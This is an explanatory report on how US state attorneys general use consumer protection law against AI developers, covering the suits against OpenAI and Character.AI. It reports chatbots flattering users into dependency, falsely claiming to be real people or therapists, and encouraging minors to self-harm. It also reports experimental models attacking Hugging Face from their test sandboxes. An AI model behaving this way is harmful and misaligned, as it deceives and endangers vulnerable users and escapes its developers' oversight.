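# State attorneys general as enforcers of how AI models behave

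## What a state attorney general can do to a company

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of an American state. The office advises state agencies, represents them in court, handles criminal appeals and brings civil suits on the public's behalf, including consumer protection suits, according to *What Attorneys General Do* by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the officeholders' nonpartisan forum. NAAG reports that voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, the governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. State attorneys general do not work for the federal government, so a change of policy in Washington does not by itself stop a state's case.

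Since 2025, state attorneys general have turned their attention to AI. In November of that year the Attorney General Alliance, another of their associations, announced a bipartisan AI task force, and one of its leaders, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, complained that Congress had not put basic protections in place. A month later, 42 attorneys general demanded in a letter that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) records both the task force and the letter. Such a letter is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks a lawsuit, usually under a consumer law written decades before ChatGPT.

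### The statutes

That law is the UDAP statute, a state law that forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. It follows a federal model. In 1938 Congress banned such practices in commerce and charged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with enforcing the ban. States began to pass their own versions in the 1960s, and by 1981 every state had one. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) attributes this partly to a growing consumer movement and partly to worry that the FTC had too little capacity or might come under the influence of the industries it policed. The law professor Dee Pridgen, in an abstract that Public Citizen reprints, traces the state laws to a cooperative effort between the FTC and the states.

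Deception, in these statutes, means a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to a decision. Unfairness usually means a practice that causes substantial harm which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which its benefits do not outweigh, though the wording varies (Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" as "unconscionable"). Both are broad standards, unlike narrow rules such as Oregon's ban on selling newer cars with mercury light switches. The enforcer, and then a court, decides whether a new practice falls under them, so an attorney general could sue over a chatbot without a legislature first having to mention chatbots. Broad standards also make enforcement harder to predict. Cox and colleagues concede that they make it less consistent, especially where several enforcers hold the same power.

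Consumers can also sue under the state statutes, but they generally have to prove more. A private plaintiff must usually show that they suffered a loss and, in many states, that they relied on the false statement. An attorney general can usually win without proving either, by showing that the practice was likely to mislead people. This difference is large for AI products because many people use chatbots for free, and in California a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state also never accepted the terms of service, so a clause that sends users to private arbitration does not bind it. Some statutes, however, allow a penalty only if the company acted knowingly or on purpose.

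### From complaint to settlement

A case typically begins with consumer complaints or a press report. The office can then issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions before any lawsuit is filed. Private plaintiffs must sue before they can demand documents. An attorney general investigating a chatbot could obtain the company's internal test results, or staff messages about a known fault, before deciding what to allege. Frankel, Chandler and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*, add that the offices can also compel testimony, and warn companies that these powers often put them on the defensive early.

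The two sides then negotiate. If they agree before the state sues, they usually sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written settlement that mostly comes without an admission of wrongdoing. Some states also require a court to approve it. Alternatively, they can settle through a consent judgment. The state files a complaint and the agreed settlement, sometimes on the same day, and the judge enters the settlement as a court order, so the court can punish a breach. If talks fail, the state sues and the case moves towards a ruling or a trial, though the two sides can still settle at any point.

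Trials are rare. Cox and colleagues collected all 798 UDAP cases that state and federal enforcers resolved in 2014. Single states brought 671 of them, and judges, juries or hearing officers decided only 28 of those. Another 104 ended by default, typically because the defendant did not contest the claim, and the remaining four-fifths settled. The states lost one of the 28 contested cases, an Indiana trial over misleading mail solicitations.

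This record probably overstates a state's chances against an AI company. The most common targets in 2014 were home-repair contractors and car dealers. In just over half of the state cases, the state sued only individuals, or the largest business it sued had revenue below $592,000 or no more than six employees. Only 47 cases involved a company with more than 400 employees or more than about $166 million in revenue. OpenAI can afford a long court fight, which a roofer with five employees cannot. Even in 2014, 28% of the state cases that lasted at least 60 days after filing took two years or more. The figures are old, though the states' practices had changed little by 2018, apart from a rise in the number of cases. The figures are also a poor guide to which states will act on AI. Kentucky resolved no UDAP cases in 2014 and California only two, and both have since sued AI companies.

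Many attorneys general also want settlements. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026), written by lawyers who advise companies in such cases, reports that state enforcers have openly called enforcement actions and substantial settlements the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage.

### What the state can win

The standard UDAP remedies are injunctions, restitution and civil penalties. The title of California's filing against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, names most of the remedies available to a state attorney general. Abatement comes from public nuisance law, a separate body of law about interference with rights held by the whole public.

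An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Excluding defaults, states obtained an injunction, or a settlement promise to the same effect, in 96% of their 2014 cases. About a quarter of the restrictions that Cox and colleagues catalogued in state cases only barred the defendant from breaking the UDAP statute again, but 38% of the state cases included a ban on some form of business. Few of the restrictions had an end date.

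Restitution returns money to the consumers who lost it. It seldom ends the company's legal trouble, because consumers can usually take the money and still sue. They had to give up their own claims in exchange for payment in only seven of the single-state cases.

A civil penalty goes to the state and does not have to match anyone's loss. The sums are often small. When a single state won money for itself in 2014, the median amount was about $12,000, and states suspended all or part of the penalty in 44% of the cases that had one. A suspended penalty can help hold the defendant to the agreement, since the money falls due if the defendant breaks it. The largest companies can face much larger sums. Weaver and colleagues note that Texas, acting alone, announced a $1.375 billion settlement with Google over data privacy in May 2025.

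Statutes cap the penalty for each violation, at $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law and $10,000 under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The total penalty depends much more on what counts as one violation than on the cap. Suppose a chatbot company runs 12 advertisements over 500 days in a hypothetical state with a $10,000 cap, each falsely promising that its product is safe for children, and 200,000 minors in the state use it. The maximum penalty would be $120,000 if each advertisement counts as a violation, $5 million if each day does, and $2 billion if each minor does.

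| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| each advertisement | 12 | $120,000 |
| each day | 500 | $5 million |
| each minor user | 200,000 | $2 billion |

The conduct and the cap are the same in every row, yet the highest figure is more than 16,000 times the lowest. Counting every user on every day would bring the total to $1 trillion. No court would order that, because the judge can choose a figure below the cap and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the maximum still affects negotiations. A company that risks $120,000 can treat it as an advertising cost, while one that risks even a tenth of $2 billion has a reason to offer changes to its product. If the statute does not define what counts as one violation, the lawyers will argue about it from the first meeting.

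### When several states act

A multistate action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that several attorneys general conduct jointly. Modern multistate actions began with a General Motors settlement in the late 1970s, and by 2021 the states were concluding 25 to 35 a year, by NAAG's count. A typical large one is the Equifax settlement, which followed a 2017 data breach affecting nearly 150 million people. Fifty attorneys general obtained a $425 million fund for consumers and $175 million for the states, and Equifax had to reorganise its data security team and change its procedures nationwide. Such nationwide changes are a large attraction of multistate actions. No single state's law governs the whole country, but a company that has to change its systems for dozens of states will often change them for all.

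Joining a multistate investigation is voluntary. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* summarises how attorneys general and senior staff from Illinois and Tennessee described the process at a forum of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). States pool money and expertise, but each remains sovereign and can leave at any time. NAAG provides administrative help and has no say in whom the states investigate or on what terms they settle. The panel admitted that the process is often very slow, because the states argue with the company over confidentiality and with one another over strategy, their laws differ, and the documents take a long time to read.

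A small executive committee of states handles most of the work and leads the negotiations. States volunteer for it, as Ohio does in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, a law-school exercise about an invented retailer. According to Cox and colleagues, some other states contribute only a signature, joining because a state that stays out can forfeit millions of dollars. They also report that nine especially active states held almost half of all the leadership posts in the 2014 cases. The committee's control of the settlement money causes resentment. At a conference session described in Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process*, panelists from Illinois and the Northern Mariana Islands objected that committees sometimes divide it unfairly.

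Large groups of states get results that single states rarely get. Seven of the cases resolved in 2014 were brought by 42 or more states. All seven settled, and among the settlements that brought in money for the governments involved, the median was $30 million.

Some offices also hire private law firms on a contingency fee, which gives the firm a share of the money if the state wins and nothing if it loses. This lets a small office take on a very large defendant. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute, accuse attorneys general of handing public cases to lawyers who fund their campaigns. Cox and colleagues found outside lawyers in the court papers of only ten of the 671 single-state cases, eight of them from Mississippi and Nevada. In those ten cases and two similar ones from South Carolina, the state obtained limits on the company's future conduct only three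 times, compared with about 96% of state cases overall. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the papers do not show how each firm earned its fee. Still, a lawyer paid a share of the money has little reason to spend months negotiating how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

In parallel suits, by contrast, several states sue separately over the same conduct, each in its own court and under its own law, with no committee to speak for them. A settlement with one state doesn't resolve the claims of the others, and two judges can read similar statutes differently. Each state also has to build its own case, though it can borrow from other states' work. South Carolina stayed out of two multistate actions against drug companies, then settled closely similar cases of its own in 2014.

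The AI cases of 2026 so far look more like parallel suits than one national action. Kentucky sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, in January over harm from the way its product works. Pennsylvania sued the same company in the spring, but through its Department of State, which accused the chatbots of practising medicine without a licence. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April into a chatbot's part in a violent incident, and the state later brought a civil suit against OpenAI. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for young users (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026). Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court the same month, alleging that the product gave harmful advice and was addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT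 Safety Claims*). California sued OpenAI in mid-November over a cyberattack that the company's experimental models had carried out on another company in July (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

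## Deception: false or misleading claims about an AI model

To win a deception case against an AI developer, a state only has to show that a claim the company made about its model was likely to mislead people, not that the model is badly designed. States relied heavily on this theory in all nine complaints they filed against OpenAI in October 2026.

### What the state must prove

Under the usual test, which many states take from the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. Courts look at the overall impression, so literally true sentences can still deceive, and small print rarely corrects a misleading headline. If a company aims a product at teenagers, the test is how a reasonable teenager would understand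 the claim. Some states protect gullible consumers more than the federal test does. Arizona courts have considered whether a claim would mislead the least sophisticated reader, and Texas courts have considered whether it would mislead an ordinary person who may be credulous.

The federal test for deception does not depend on the company's state of mind, so a false claim about a model can be deceptive even if the developer sincerely believes it. Several of the states now suing OpenAI do have a state-of-mind requirement, mostly for omissions.

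| State | False statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | no intent to deceive needed | the company meant others to rely on the omission |
| Arkansas | knowing, for most listed misstatements | the company meant others to rely on the omission |
| Iowa | no intent or knowledge needed for an injunction or refunds | the company meant others to rely on the omission |
| Kansas | the company knew or had reason to know, for most listed misstatements | wilful |
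| Texas | generally no intent needed | the company knew the fact and hid it to win the customer |

An attorney general who sues a company over an omission therefore usually needs evidence of what the company's staff knew. None of the five requires its attorney general to prove reliance.

The law also allows sales talk that is too vague to be false, such as "the most helpful assistant ever made," which lawyers call puffery. "Clinicians review every flagged conversation" is a factual claim, because somebody could check it. "Safe" can be either, depending on its context. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's under a federal advertising law over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan was opinion on its own but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it beside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because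 it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, "safe" may be puffery on a billboard, but it is a factual claim about the product when it appears on a page for parents, above a list of controls.

A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC established this duty in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, and it expects more evidence when a false claim could do more harm. Iowa and Kansas wrote versions of the duty into their statutes, and Iowa requires the seller to prove that it had a reasonable basis for the claim. In California, public prosecutors can demand the evidence behind an advertisement, but private plaintiffs cannot. The duty is relevant to AI because developers often advertise test scores. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when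 independent testing had found 53% on general text.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Texas reached the first state settlement over claims of this kind in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the model makes up, such as a drug the patient never took. The attorney general's office said its investigation found that the advertised figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

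The office published no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how inaccurate the company's claim was. But the claim would have been very hard to support. Even if reviewers found no severe errors in a random sample of summaries, they would need to check about 300,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. The advertised rate also depends on who decides that an error is "severe" and on whether errors are counted per summary or per sentence, so a company can lower it a great deal by changing either definition, without changing the model.

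The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance with a five-year term. If Pieces advertises a measurement of its product's output, it must either explain what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to measure performance and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers what kind of data and models it used, what the product is for, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and the misuses that could harm patients.

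Pieces paid no penalty, admitted nothing and publicly disputed the state's account. No judge decided whether the advertised rate was deceptive. And the buyers were hospitals, which can question a vendor closely about its statistics. Still, the settlement terms show that an ordinary deception statute can apply even to a technical claim about a model's error rate.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. On the first page of its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites the company's web page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." The state is seeking, among other relief, an order to stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

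Eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the courts: Maricopa County in Arizona, Faulkner County in Arkansas, Ada County in Idaho, Polk County in Iowa, Shawnee County in Kansas, Lewis and Clark County in Montana, Buffalo County in Nebraska and Mason County in West Virginia. The states share the same outside counsel, and long passages of the complaints are identical. This gives them some of the savings of a multistate action, while each keeps its own case.

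*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports the reasons the attorneys general gave at a joint press conference. Brenna Bird of Iowa said that separate suits let each state use its own consumer law. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had submitted more than 150 bills, most of which had not had a committee vote. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Kris Mayes of Arizona is a Democrat.

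*A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the states seek civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt tests of advanced AI until OpenAI has certain safeguards in place. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). It also claims negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Montana relies partly on its privacy law. Iowa asks for higher penalties because of harm to older residents, and accuses OpenAI of courting them with events for seniors.

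Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October in Collin County. Its petition has one count under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and another under a state law on children's online safety. The state says that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers and falsely presented it as reliable, as safe and as having human emotions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) calls unusual. The state asks for civil penalties, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models.

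Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was in a close race for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign. These circumstances are a reason to read the petition's rhetoric with care, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's statements were true. Mayes, who has no such backer, makes many of the same allegations.

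Much of the evidence is second-hand for now. The states draw on chat logs, whistleblowers' accounts and private lawsuits, including suits by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged a child's suicide or approved a fatal mix of drugs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counts around 80 injury and state suits against the company. If the states' suits survive early motions to dismiss, the states can demand OpenAI's internal records, which would be much better evidence of what the company knew.

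### Arizona's deception counts

Arizona's complaint is a good guide to the others because it relies entirely on consumer protection law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary, the state alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings, hid design features that make users dependent, and failed to secure its test environments. Some of these allegations are much stronger than others.

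The safety claim is the broadest and the most exposed to the puffery defence. The states try to make it concrete by attacking what OpenAI did to appear safe. Bernard and Hendrix mention OpenAI's nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep. The complaints also describe guardrails that users can easily get around and models released after too little testing. A jury could assess each of these. But the states still have to connect them to something an ordinary user saw, since few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's corporate structure.

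Suitability for teenagers is a narrower subject that parents plainly care about. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replies that its version for teenagers has safeguards "designed to reduce" their exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. This careful wording describes a purpose and promises no result, so a single terrible conversation would not make it false. A plain statement that ChatGPT is appropriate for a 13-year-old would be much easier to challenge.

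Claims about human oversight are probably the easiest to check, because the court would not have to decide anything about how a language model works. If a company says that people review dangerous conversations, its records will show how many reviewers it employed, how many conversations the software flagged and how many a person read.

An app-store rating is a specific claim about age. The states object that OpenAI claimed ratings of 12+ and 13+ for an app that exposes children to harmful content. Apple bases its ratings on a questionnaire that the developer fills in, so wrong answers would be the developer's own statements, even if OpenAI argued that the store issues the rating under its own rules. OpenAI says ChatGPT is meant for users aged 13 and over, so the 12+ rating is awkward regardless of who is responsible for it.

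The hidden design features are sycophancy, meaning the chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or safety, and its imitation of human feeling. Arizona calls them "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users, and says that OpenAI concealed how they foster dependency. (Whether the design itself is unlawful is a question of unfairness.) Because the count concerns an omission, the state must show that OpenAI intended people to rely on its silence. OpenAI can fairly reply that in spring 2025 it publicly admitted that an update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and withdrew it. The state can answer that hardly any users read the company's blog, and that OpenAI did not tell users that later models may flatter them too when it apologized for one faulty update.

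The count about test environments looks like the weakest consumer law claim. It concerns sandboxes, the closed systems in which developers test models, and hacking incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Alabama began investigating in August whether the incident broke its deceptive practices act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Materiality is difficult to show, because a person choosing a chatbot for homework may not care how securely the company tests unreleased models. The argument is stronger if OpenAI advertised its security, or if the same weakness put users' data at risk.

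### OpenAI's answers

Levy reports that OpenAI has publicly defended ChatGPT by saying that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that the product reminds people to take breaks, and that outside experts review the company's policies and the model's behaviour. OpenAI told both the eight states and Texas that it wants AI policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This may well be true, but an average is poor evidence about dependency. If 2% of teenagers used it for five hours a day and everyone else for nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, but some of them may also confide in it late at night. Statements like these are also claims about the product, so a future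 complaint could quote them.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the deception counts. With Florida and Texas included, ten state courts could consider much the same allegations. The FTC may also get involved. On the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for marketing materials and for documents about safeguards and security incidents.

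### Hard cases

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a long technical document that reports test results and known risks. Suppose a card gives a 2% failure rate on "multi-turn self-harm evaluations", while the advertisements call the model safe for teenagers. The disclosure is honest, and a researcher would understand it. A parent would probably never see it, and might not realise that, if the test reflects real use, a 2% rate means 1,000 failures in 50,000 such conversations. Under the overall-impression test, the card would not cure the advertisement. It could even help the state by proving that the company knew about the flaw. A business customer who received the card before signing a contract would have a much weaker complaint. The Pieces settlement suggests a sensible middle course, in which the company puts the figure where the customer will read it and explains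 what it means.

A chatbot that tells a user it is a licensed therapist makes a false statement that anyone can check in a public register. The company will say that the model produced the words and no employee approved them. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. That decision does not bind American courts, but its reasoning applies easily to these cases, especially in states where the attorney general does not have to prove intent. The context of the statement matters more than who produced it. A distressed 14-year-old who asks whether the chatbot is really qualified and is told yes has plainly been deceived, unlike an adult who asks it to play a therapist in a story. A small notice saying that characters are fictional would not help much if the character itself denies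 it. Texas's complaint about "human emotions" is harder to prove, because no public record shows whether a chatbot has feelings, so the state would do better to focus on what the user took the words to mean.

Privacy law offers a precedent that could make AI companies' voluntary safety promises enforceable. No general federal statute required websites to publish privacy policies, but many did, and from 1998 the FTC sued companies that broke them. Similarly, if an AI developer's website says that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, the statement becomes false when it releases an untested one. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because plans change and a broken promise does not prove that the company was lying when it made it. Arizona's statute forbids a "false promise", but the state would normally need evidence that the company never meant to keep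 its word or had no reasonable basis for giving it. The promise must also matter to customers, which is a problem for pledges about research budgets. The commitments AI companies made in the White House accord of September 2026 would face the same problem, unless the companies went on to advertise them. Companies can also protect themselves by using words such as "aim" and "intend", or by reserving the right to change the policy.

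A Texas claim for omission would fail if a company had never tested whether its chatbot worsens delusions over months of conversation and had no other sign of the problem, because the company would not have concealed a known fact. But if the same company advertised the chatbot as safe for long-term emotional support, the lack of testing would count against it, because it would have made a claim without evidence. For false statements, Kansas law also covers what a company had reason to know, so a developer there can't escape liability simply by ignoring warnings from its own staff.

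### Companies that say little

The doctrine therefore gives developers a reason to disclose less. If one developer publishes a safety policy, test results and a guide for parents, an attorney general will find dozens of statements to test against the facts. If another releases an equally dangerous model with only an "as is" licence, there will be almost none. A cautious lawyer at the first company might recommend publishing less, which would leave researchers and the public less informed.

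Full disclosure has a similar effect. If a company stated on its sign-up screen that the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, most of the deception claim would disappear, although teenagers could still sign up. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which Texas quotes at the top of its petition, does OpenAI little good as a disclosure. The remark suggests he was not hiding the risks, but almost no users in 2026 would have had it in mind, and it has nothing to do with self-harm or medical advice.

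Omissions can also deceive. A company that advertises its parental controls without mentioning that children easily bypass them has told a half-truth, and courts treat half-truths much like false statements. Even a company that advertises nothing implies, by offering a product to the public, that the product is reasonably fit for its ordinary use. Companies therefore gain less by staying silent, especially about consumer chatbots, which they can't sell without describing them somehow.

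In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, which had sold tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver when someone opened the fuel cap. The company had known of the danger for years and had not properly warned farmers. The roughly 1.3 million tractors had seriously burned about a dozen people, at least one fatally. The FTC held that a risk this rare did not falsify the implied claim that the tractors were fit for use, so the company's silence was not deceptive. It still found the company liable because failing to warn was unfair.

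## Unfairness: harm caused by how a chatbot is designed

An attorney general can bring an unfairness claim against a company that described its product honestly, or said nothing about it, if the way the product works does enough harm. Unfairness is harder to prove than deception, because the state has to show how the design harmed people and, in many states, that the harm outweighs the benefits.

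### The federal test and the older one

Congress wrote the three-part test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC must prove that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The statute also covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

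An older and looser test is called the cigarette rule because the FTC set it out in 1964 while writing rules on cigarette advertising. Its three factors are whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. Courts that follow the rule usually don't require all three. In 1978 the FTC used its unfairness power to propose restrictions on television advertising to young children, and after a fierce backlash it narrowed the test in 1980. Under the 1994 law, public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be the main reason for it.

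State courts did not have to follow. Connecticut and Illinois still use the cigarette rule, Montana's supreme court adopted a version of it in 2009, and California's appeal courts disagree about which test governs consumer cases. *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* broadly divides the state statutes into "Little FTC Acts" modelled on the federal law and acts modelled on a uniform law about deceptive trade practices. The National Consumer Law Center (2018), an advocacy group that graded every state's statute, found that many states ban unfair or unconscionable practices as well as deceptive ones, and that legislation or court decisions had narrowed the statutes in dozens of states. Some states have no general ban on unfairness. South Dakota's general ban covers only deception. Virginia lists many forbidden practices, but its catch-all item covers only other kinds of deception and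 fraud. New York's main consumer statute had the same gap until February 2026, when an amendment gave the attorney general power over unfair and abusive practices.

Several states use the word "unconscionable" instead of "unfair". A state-by-state guide on Mondaq lists Arkansas among the states that ban "deceptive and unconscionable" practices, while Arizona bans deceptive or unfair ones. The term comes from contract law, where judges refuse to enforce grossly one-sided bargains. Kansas courts consider, among other things, whether the seller took advantage of a customer who could not protect their own interests because of infirmity, ignorance or a similar factor, and whether the customer could get any real benefit from the deal. This test suits a case about a company that exploits lonely 13-year-olds. It fits poorly when a free chatbot gives most people good answers and some people terrible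 ones, because there is no obviously lopsided bargain.

The states that have sued AI companies therefore have to prove quite different things about the same chatbot.

| State | Test for a harmful practice that deceived nobody |
|---|---|
| Arizona | unfair, with FTC interpretations as a guide |
| Iowa | substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh |
| Montana | offends public policy, and is also unscrupulous or substantially harmful |
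| Florida | unfair or unconscionable |
| Kentucky | unconscionable, which is how the statute defines "unfair" |
| Arkansas and Kansas | unconscionable |
| Texas | the general ban that the state enforces covers deception; consumers can sue over unconscionable conduct |

### Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies

Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers who defend companies. The state's outside law firm had helped lead the opioid and social media litigation. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) on 8 January in Franklin Circuit Court against Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The company runs Character.AI, where more than 20 million people a month talk to invented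 characters, many created by other users.

The state alleges that the company built its characters to form emotional bonds and gave them poor safeguards. Until late 2025, the app accepted whatever birth date a user typed in. Characters claimed to be real people, contradicting the on-screen disclaimer. A reporter posing as a 16-year-old found a character that encouraged extreme dieting. The app's warning appeared only after the harmful advice and did not end the chat. The complaint also describes two children, Sewell Setzer, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, who died by suicide after long relationships with characters. Juliana had mentioned her suicidal intention to the chatbots 55 times, and the app never alerted her parents or sought help.

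Kentucky argues at length that the founders knew the technology was dangerous. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot that Google decided not to release. Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and described the startup's plan as "launch as fast as we can". The state treats this as proof, but a jury could also read Shazeer's comments as ordinary remarks about cautious employers, so the company's internal records would be better evidence.

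Many of those records were blacked out in January because Kentucky had obtained them under a confidentiality agreement. A less redacted version became public in October. In it, Kentucky alleges that characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The conversations date from 2025, and some allegedly involved children. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards. This is mildly reassuring about the current product, but one reporter's attempts are weak evidence about rare failures and no evidence about earlier versions.

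The complaint has five counts:

- unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices, under the state's Consumer Protection Act
- unfair collection and exploitation of children's data, under the same act
- violation of a data protection act that had taken effect a week earlier
- violation of other privacy protections in Kentucky's statutes and constitution
- unjust enrichment, a claim to take back profits that it would be unjust to keep

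Kentucky wants permanent injunctions, the company's profits from the conduct, and $2,000 for each wilful violation of the Consumer Protection Act. If the company broke an injunction, it could owe up to $25,000 per violation. But the requested injunctions would mostly forbid further unfair or deceptive acts in general terms, without specifying an age check or a way of handling suicidal users.

The state also does not commit to one legal test. It calls the conduct unconscionable, repeats the cigarette rule's language about immoral and unscrupulous acts, and adds parts of the federal test. The count about children's data is the only one that includes the claim that benefits do not outweigh the harm. The main count does not mention benefits, which would be a serious gap in Iowa but may not be one in Kentucky.

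No court is known to have ruled on these claims before Character Technologies went bankrupt in October. The closest guide is a Kentucky case against TikTok under the same statute. In February 2026 the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let the state pursue its claim that TikTok designed its app to exploit young people's developmental vulnerabilities. The judge found that the state had alleged substantial injury and a lack of countervailing benefits. The ruling helps Kentucky, but the judge had to assume every allegation was true, and her decision does not bind the court in Franklin County. A federal judge in Florida had already allowed a claim under that state's unfair practices act in the lawsuit by Sewell's mother, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Google and Character.AI settled suits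 in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) notes, so that case will not produce a verdict.

### Substantial harm

Death and serious self-harm count as substantial harm, and rare harm can count too if it is severe. The tractors in the International Harvester case had burned about one person for every 100,000 sold, and the FTC still found the company's silence unfair. At the same rate, roughly 200 of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would be harmed.

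Causation is much harder to prove. Many suicidal teenagers talk to chatbots because they are already suicidal, and a company can point to an earlier diagnosis or trouble at school. A chat log in which the chatbot encourages a child to die is strong evidence about that child. To show that the design harms users in general, a state would want to compare similar users who had different versions of the product.

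Emotional dependence raises a further problem. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. An attorney general in a state that follows the FTC should therefore look for consequences that a doctor, school or bank could record, such as lost sleep, absence from class, or subscriptions that users tried and failed to give up. Sewell, for example, withdrew from his family, developed problems at school and paid $9.99 a month for the premium service.

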